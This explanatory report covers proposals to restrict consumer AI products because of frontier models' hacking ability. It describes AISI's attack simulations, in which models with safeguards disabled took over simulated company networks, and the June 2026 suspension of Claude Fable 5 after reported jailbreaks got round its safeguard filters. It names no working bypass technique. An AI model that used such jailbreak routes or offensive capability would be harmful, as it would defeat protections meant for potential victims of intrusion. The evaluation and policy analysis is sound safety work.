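# Restricting consumer AI products because of advanced AI hacking ability: proposals, feasibility and side effects

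## Consumer AI products and what frontier models can do in cyberattacks

A consumer AI product is an AI service that anyone can sign up for without vetting, such as a chat app or a coding agent (a program that writes, runs and corrects code for its user). The best of these products run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier models are good at programming, and a model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find the flaws that let intruders in. During 2026, several of them became better at finding such flaws than all but a few human specialists, and governments and AI companies began to argue about whether the public should have access to these models. The answer depends on how software attacks work and on which version of a model the public gets, which is seldom the version that was tested.

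### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose an online shop shows each customer an invoice at a web address that ends in a number. A customer whose invoice is number 1041 changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. The shop's software checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as a short script that counts through every invoice number and saves each page. A patch is the programmer's correction, in this case perhaps a single line that compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer. A flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's maker has no fix for it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw.

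Most vulnerabilities are harder to see than this one. Many are errors in how a program handles memory, where an overlong input can overwrite neighbouring data and let an outsider run their own code. An attack on a company also tends to need several flaws or mistakes in a row. The intruder gets into one machine, searches it for passwords or access keys, uses those to reach a second machine, and continues until some account gives control of the whole network.

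Finding a flaw to fix it and finding it to attack are nearly the same work. A security tester who reviews the shop's code reads how it fetches invoices, suspects that a check is missing, and tries number 1042 to make sure. A thief does the same. The tester usually wants a working exploit too, because a suspected flaw may be a false alarm until someone demonstrates it, and because the shop's programmers will want to rerun the exploit after the patch to confirm that it fails. The two differ only at the end, when the tester writes to the shop and the thief runs the script against the live site. Specialists call such a skill dual-use because it serves both defence and attack. It is therefore hard for a developer to make a model that helps testers and refuses thieves, since both may type the same request. Patches are also dual-use, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see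 where the flaw was, and customers who have not yet installed the update still have it.

### Levels of access to one model

How much of a model's hacking ability a person can use depends on how the developer offers the model. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has offered one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has safeguard filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block or divert those they classify as dangerous. Public access to it stopped for a time in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page that also carries older announcements, describes the other version, Claude Mythos 5, as available only to "a small group of vetted partners" and says Anthropic aims to widen access later.

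OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the public version has tightened safeguards against the riskier kinds of cybersecurity help. OpenAI offers a version that refuses fewer such requests only to approved security users, through a programme named Daybreak, and continues to monitor how they use it. Giving vetted people or organisations capabilities that the public lacks is called trusted access.

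People can reach a model in three ways other than the public and vetted versions, and a rule on consumer products would affect these to different degrees.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | What limits help with hacking | Would a rule on consumer products reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app or coding agent | Anyone who signs up | Refusals learned in training, safeguard filters, monitoring of accounts | Yes |
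| Open developer interface | Anyone who signs up and pays, through software of their own | Usually much the same protections | Only if the rule covers all access without vetting |
| Vetted access | People and organisations that the developer has checked | Fewer refusals, with monitoring | No |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer's own rules | No |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing that the user cannot remove | Not the downloaded copy, though it could reach a company that offers the model as a public service |

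A restriction would need its most careful wording for the developer interface, which lets a customer's program send requests directly to the model. The customer supplies the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. A coding agent is a model in a harness chosen by its developer, but anyone with access to the interface can build a different harness, such as one that scans a network and tries passwords. If a rule covered chat apps but not the interface, ordinary users would lose the app, while anyone able to install a free agent program and paste in an access key could still use the model.

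A rule on consumer AI products would have the least reach over models with downloadable weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, which are a model's trained parameters, can run the model without the developer's supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is downloadable, already performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) on some of the institute's tests.

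Internal use comes before all other kinds of use. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November, some days before its launch. OpenAI and a government tester therefore had access to a model that could break into networks before there was any product to restrict.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

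The split between public and vetted models became public knowledge in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale, citing its hacking ability. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company also published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model that customers could not buy.

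Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so that the people who maintain the most widely used software could search that software for flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and Quartz (2026) put the company's commitment at up to $100 million in usage credits. By 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

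That figure counts the flaws found. Each flaw still needs a patch, and users have to install it, so the figure overstates how much Glasswing protected the public, and that protection is harder to measure. The episode shows that a developer can keep a model from the public and still use it for the public's benefit. The developer did so by choice. A rule on consumer products would have changed nothing in April, because Mythos Preview was never a consumer product.

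### The UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations

Outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview are valuable because Anthropic had an interest in describing its model as powerful. AISI ran two kinds of test and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

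An intruder has to combine many skills that puzzles test one at a time, so AISI built a simulated computer network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones". The attack on it has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and performance was still improving at that limit.

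A real company would have been a harder target than the simulated one, which had no defenders and lacked the defensive software that companies often run. The model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so it could make mistakes and try again. On a live network, a clumsy scan can lead security staff to disconnect the machine it came from, which ends the attack. The test also skipped the break-in, because the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

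In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier version's success rate. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview improved without a change of name, which is a problem for any rule that relies on one test of a named model.

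AISI also estimates how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. It takes a set of self-contained hacking tasks, establishes how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above that trend. How far above is unclear because the test doesn't have enough long tasks to measure it. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

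So the institute built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and lacks the weak route that range contained for the model to discover, so any way in has to be one its builders overlooked. Designing, building and hardening it took five months.

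Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin, a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027, according to Geo News'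 *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Zero Energy only partly reproduces the conditions of a real company network. It has automated security controls but still no staff who monitor the network and respond to attacks, so the result is not evidence that the models could escape detection or keep their access for long. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which removes some obstacles but also some ways in, such as an employee who clicks on a phishing link. A more important limitation is a set-up mistake that, as Thesis9 explains, gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They received no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. Their twelve successes in twelve attempts are therefore strong evidence that they can move through a hardened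 network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately. It regards its figures as a minimum, according to Geo News.

Evidence from real software also supports this. Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking ability of AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on actual products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports several new zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, including a memory flaw in a common database system. Irregular says it is disclosing all of them to the parties concerned. A zero-day alone is not enough for a break-in, but these findings are not artifacts of a simulation.

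The most important condition of the Zero Energy test for a rule on consumer products is that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. Someone who signs up for GPT-6.2 Astra gets a model with the ability the test measured, but with the safeguards on, so what they can do with it depends on how well the safeguards work.

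Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, responded on the day of the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported Haigh's judgement that the newest models could, and probably would, get into some British company networks, given the standard of security the NCSC usually finds there. The agency advised treating risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, disconnecting systems that do not need the internet, and patching vulnerabilities within hours of their discovery.

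## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government has only once taken a leading consumer AI model away from the public because of its hacking ability. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew the model for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July.

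### The release and the reported bypass

Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic released it on 9 June, the same day as Mythos 5, the version for vetted Project Glasswing partners. When the safeguard filters flagged a request to Fable 5, a weaker fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Subscribers to most paid plans could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

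A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would find narrower ones.

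Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way around the safeguards within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

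On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline by 10 pm. The government acted without a new law or a court hearing, and whether the Commerce Department had the legal power to do this is disputed.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

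Lutnick's letter required an export licence (government permission to supply a controlled item to foreigners) to give any foreign national access to the two models. The law firm Steptoe explains that US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a German student in Boston as well as one in Berlin, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees.

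To keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship at the moment of use. A payment card or an internet address may indicate where a person lives but does not establish their citizenship. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The order took effect at once, so the company had no time to build one. Lutnick had also warned of criminal and civil penalties, which made guessing risky.

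The suspension also affected companies that offered the model inside their own products. GitHub, which had added Fable 5 to its coding agent Copilot on launch day, suspended it across all Copilot products on 12 June (GitHub, 2026). Because the order applied to the models rather than to particular products, the chat app, coding agents, developer interface and vetted access all became unavailable at once. Anthropic's other models remained available, so members of the public went back to Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model until the Tuesday of that week.

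Nationality was also a poor indicator of whether a user was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a British bank's security team lost it. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, was baffled that a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would bar Britons from the best American models.

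### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, published the administration's case on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's. Sacks argued that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. He also argued that Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon needing regulation, so it was Anthropic's job to close any hole. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government acted "reluctantly". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* went further, reporting that Amazon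 and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing of the kind. In its statement of 12 June, the company wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. The statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this in its account of 30 June. By then it had run the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested at least eight models on the exploit, and all of them, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

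Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. However, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, in the trade publication CyberScoop, also described the capabilities in the Amazon report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. Threat analysts at the security company Recorded Future noted that the government had not publicly pointed to a clear threshold that made Fable riskier than comparable models. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the same Commerce Department that issued the order, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The evidence on the specific finding therefore favours Anthropic.

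Sacks's argument rests only partly on that finding. A bypass that yields something harmless is still evidence that the filters miss things, and the next one may yield something more serious. There was some reason to expect this, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog, thezvi, because AISI had demonstrated a more substantial jailbreak before the launch and had reported progress towards a universal one.

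Anthropic answered that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so that a small breach of the filters lets through something in this safety margin and nothing truly dangerous. Such a breach would therefore be weak evidence about whether the filters stop the most dangerous requests. The company also argued that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, and that a standard of recalling a model over one narrow bypass "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

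The underlying dispute is about how a government should judge a bypass. It could consider how much the bypass adds to the tools attackers already have, and Anthropic's evidence suggested that in June it added almost nothing. Or it could consider what the model could do if its filters failed completely. By that standard, it is hard to see how any company could sell a public version of a Mythos-class model, since the filters are the only difference between the two versions.

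### Whether there were other motives

The two sides disagree about what happened on the phone that Friday. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. These accounts may all describe the same conversation, since declining to withdraw a product within 90 minutes is not necessarily refusing to fix it, but an official in a hurry might understand it that way.

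Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days after the export order, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever" (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws but faced no restriction, which added to the suspicion.

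Security officials had a separate grievance about Mythos rather than the consumer product. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access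 in its conversations about the jailbreak.

A ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to worry about China than as a response to a jailbreak. If China was the real reason, the public lost Fable 5 because of a problem with the vetted version. Politics alone cannot explain the suspension, because the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors and the administration asked OpenAI later that month to hold back its next model. But the old quarrel may well have made officials less patient. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, blamed Anthropic's marketing, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

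### What customers and security firms lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts people with access rather than actual users, and it is a poor measure of how much they lost. Someone who used Claude to draft letters could switch to Opus 4.8 and might hardly have noticed the difference. Programmers had more reason to complain, because GitHub had recommended Fable 5 for long autonomous coding tasks. Anthropic had also promised subscribers two weeks of included use, and they received less than four days.

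The vetted users lost more, in a sense, because Mythos 5 did security work that no public model would do. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (2026, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*) that many of these companies had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the restriction shortened the time left to prepare before attackers fully adopt frontier AI. She also expected a ban on foreigners to disrupt security teams, which tend to employ people of many nationalities. The same article covers a letter of protest from more than a hundred technology and security executives.

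Businesses and government users in US-allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government over the effect on its teams in Canada.

These accounts describe lost access and lost time, but none identifies a break-in that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have prevented, and none estimates the cost of the interruption. According to Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, such a suspension could happen again and could do "significant reputational harm". The Reuters report on the prospectus, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), contains no estimate of the cost of the 18-day suspension.

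On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners whom the government had approved, with wider access planned for the following weeks. The public therefore had to wait for this model too, although it was not under any order. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 two weeks earlier had made such a request difficult to refuse.

### The settlement

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. They resumed, and Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this helped reduce friction.

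Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he waived the licence requirement for listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as for Anthropic's foreign staff. This removed the obstacle that had caused the shutdown, because Anthropic now had to establish only whether each person worked for a listed organisation, not their nationality.

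The same solution was not available for a consumer product, because its users are not on any list. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which had more safeguards but stayed offline for four more days while the version with fewer was in use. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

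He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard filter, which by its own account blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company made several further commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
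- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will assign staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint research with the government.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score high if it takes the user far beyond existing tools, works for many different offensive tasks, needs little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy for other people to obtain. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first two criteria. Such a scale might have prevented the June dispute, or at least narrowed it to a question that testers could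 answer, but it would not bind a government that acts for some other reason.

None of these terms deals with foreign nationals, who were the subject of the order. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. The only visible change related to this is in the company's privacy policy, which Anthropic amended during the suspension to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. For ordinary users, the lasting changes were a filter that interrupts more often and the likelihood that the government will test future models before their public release. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls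 but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

### Whether attacks fell

The suspension of Fable 5 was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but there is no way to tell from these 18 days whether it prevented any. Measuring the effect of a restriction requires comparing people subject to it with similar people who are not. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone on the same evening, so there was no comparison group.

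Better evidence would resemble a study of the April release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had months of data and a comparison group that never received the model. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the software companies that received Mythos Preview with Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms had always excluded. He tracked publicly recorded vulnerabilities in both groups' products before and after the launch and measured the share that attackers had used within a month of disclosure. For the companies with access, that share was 1.4% before the launch and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese group. The study concerns giving a model to defenders, so its result cannot simply be reversed to predict what happens when a government takes a model from the public.

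The June suspension cannot show whether withdrawing Fable 5 reduced attacks. At a rate of 1.4%, attackers exploit one or two of every hundred newly disclosed vulnerabilities within a month, so 18 days would produce too few cases to separate a real change from chance. Victims may also discover an intrusion only long after it began. Fable 5 had been public for less than four days before the order, which leaves almost no earlier period for comparison, and throughout the suspension attackers could still use the other models that had reproduced the Amazon finding.

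Even a complete count of attacks would be hard to interpret. If the number had stayed the same, a critic could conclude that the order was useless because attackers had other tools. Anthropic could conclude that its filters had already been preventing misuse of Fable 5, so the order had none to stop.

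## What has been proposed, and the argument for restricting public access

President Trump signed an executive order ten days before the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline. The order invited, but did not require, AI companies to show the government their strongest models before release. By early December, members of Congress, AI developers and campaign groups had proposed about a dozen further measures. Few mention consumer AI products. Most would apply to frontier models before anyone outside the company can use them, so an ordinary user would notice only that a model was delayed or never released.

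### Proposals by target and timing

If the authorities feared that criminals would use a new coding agent to break into hospitals, they could forbid the company to release the underlying model, but that would also keep it from the hospitals' own security staff. They could take only the consumer product offline and let vetted customers keep their version, or they could make the company check who its users are. They could also wait for a break-in and prosecute whoever did it, without restricting anyone else's access. The earlier measures could prevent harm that prosecution would come too late to stop, but they would affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

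The table lists the main US measures roughly from earliest to latest, with their status on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Acts on | Takes effect | What an ordinary user would notice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Development of models | Before a model exists | No stronger models, and perhaps the loss of some current ones | Pending in Congress |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation's proposal | Developers' conduct | During testing and use | Nothing | A campaign group's proposal |
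| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers' knowledge of their models | Within seven days of a discovery | Nothing directly | In a House committee |
| Executive Order 14409, review | Model | Before release | A later release | In force, voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | Model | Before release | A later release | Pending in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Model | Before release | No release without approval | Pending in the Senate |
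| SAFE AI Act | Model | Before release or internal use | A blocked or later release | Discussion draft |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Model | Before release | A blocked or later release | Known only from press reports |
| Anthropic's proposal | Model | Before release | A blocked or later release | A company's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Model | Before release or during use | A model that disappears for weeks or months | Pending in the House, revised since July |
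| Safeguard filters | Requests to a product | During use | Refusals, or answers from a weaker model | In use by developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Model, product or account | After an incident | Slower service, a missing function or no access | Pending in the House |
| Executive Order 14409, prosecutions | Harmful act | After the harm | Nothing | In force |

None of the bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

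### Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

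The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves. Customers could therefore wait months for a new version of a chat app without anyone exceeding the 30 days. Because the threshold is classified, they cannot check whether the order is why a model is late.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 4, unlike the review, targets the harm itself. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people under existing computer crime and fraud laws when they use AI to break into or damage computers.

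The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways the voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The briefing also suggests that Congress consider how the Fable 5 suspension affects companies' willingness to comply. A company that has seen a competitor's product go offline may cooperate out of fear, or may show officials as little as possible.

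The framework for these reviews was due on 1 August. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House shared an outline with a handful of technology companies that month but had not published the details by 10 September. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document. Companies were also uncertain. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place among the trusted partners as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

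OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework existed, when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a limited release on 26 June. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI described its partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials chose the list or only that they saw it. The company added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

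On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, after ordinary users had waited twelve days for that decision. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, saw the episode as "formalizing the practice of government approval" for public releases. A week later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

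Both descriptions can be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, and the order explicitly avoids creating a licence. But a company that asks for permission and waits for officials to agree before launching is acting as if it needed a licence. The arrangement has some of the effects of licensing but few of the protections. An applicant for a real licence would normally know the criteria, receive reasons for the decision and be able to appeal.

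In the autumn the administration extended the cooperative approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on 29 September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six developers joined the accord, which a new body called the Super Intelligence Force is to carry out. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, notes that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the industry set up an organisation to regulate itself. The Force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has since given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Ordinary users would notice these measures only if an auditor's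 findings delayed a model.

### Legal powers to block a release

Anthropic objected to the June order but wants the government to have a similar, stronger power. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law that would let the government "block or deter" the release of a model that could well cause a catastrophe, with fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The risks that would justify using this power are cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that escape control, and AI that automates AI research.

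The proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. Anthropic combines the blocking power with safeguards against misuse of that power, which may explain how it can hold both positions. The company also recommends that government and industry develop safeguards together "so that cyber capabilities can be shared broadly". The public would therefore lose access to a model only if the safeguards were not good enough.

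Three senators tried to write such a power into law in September: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters reported the terms from unnamed aides and a lobbyist. The bill would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, a legal obligation known as a duty of care. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of one of the Reuters stories, adds that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests and notes that the draft would override state AI laws.

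It is unclear whether this draft would have allowed a model to be blocked for hacking ability alone. Cruz wrote on X that the three were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and he did not mention cyberattacks. The talks soon stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that there was no agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already described Trump as opposed to regulation.

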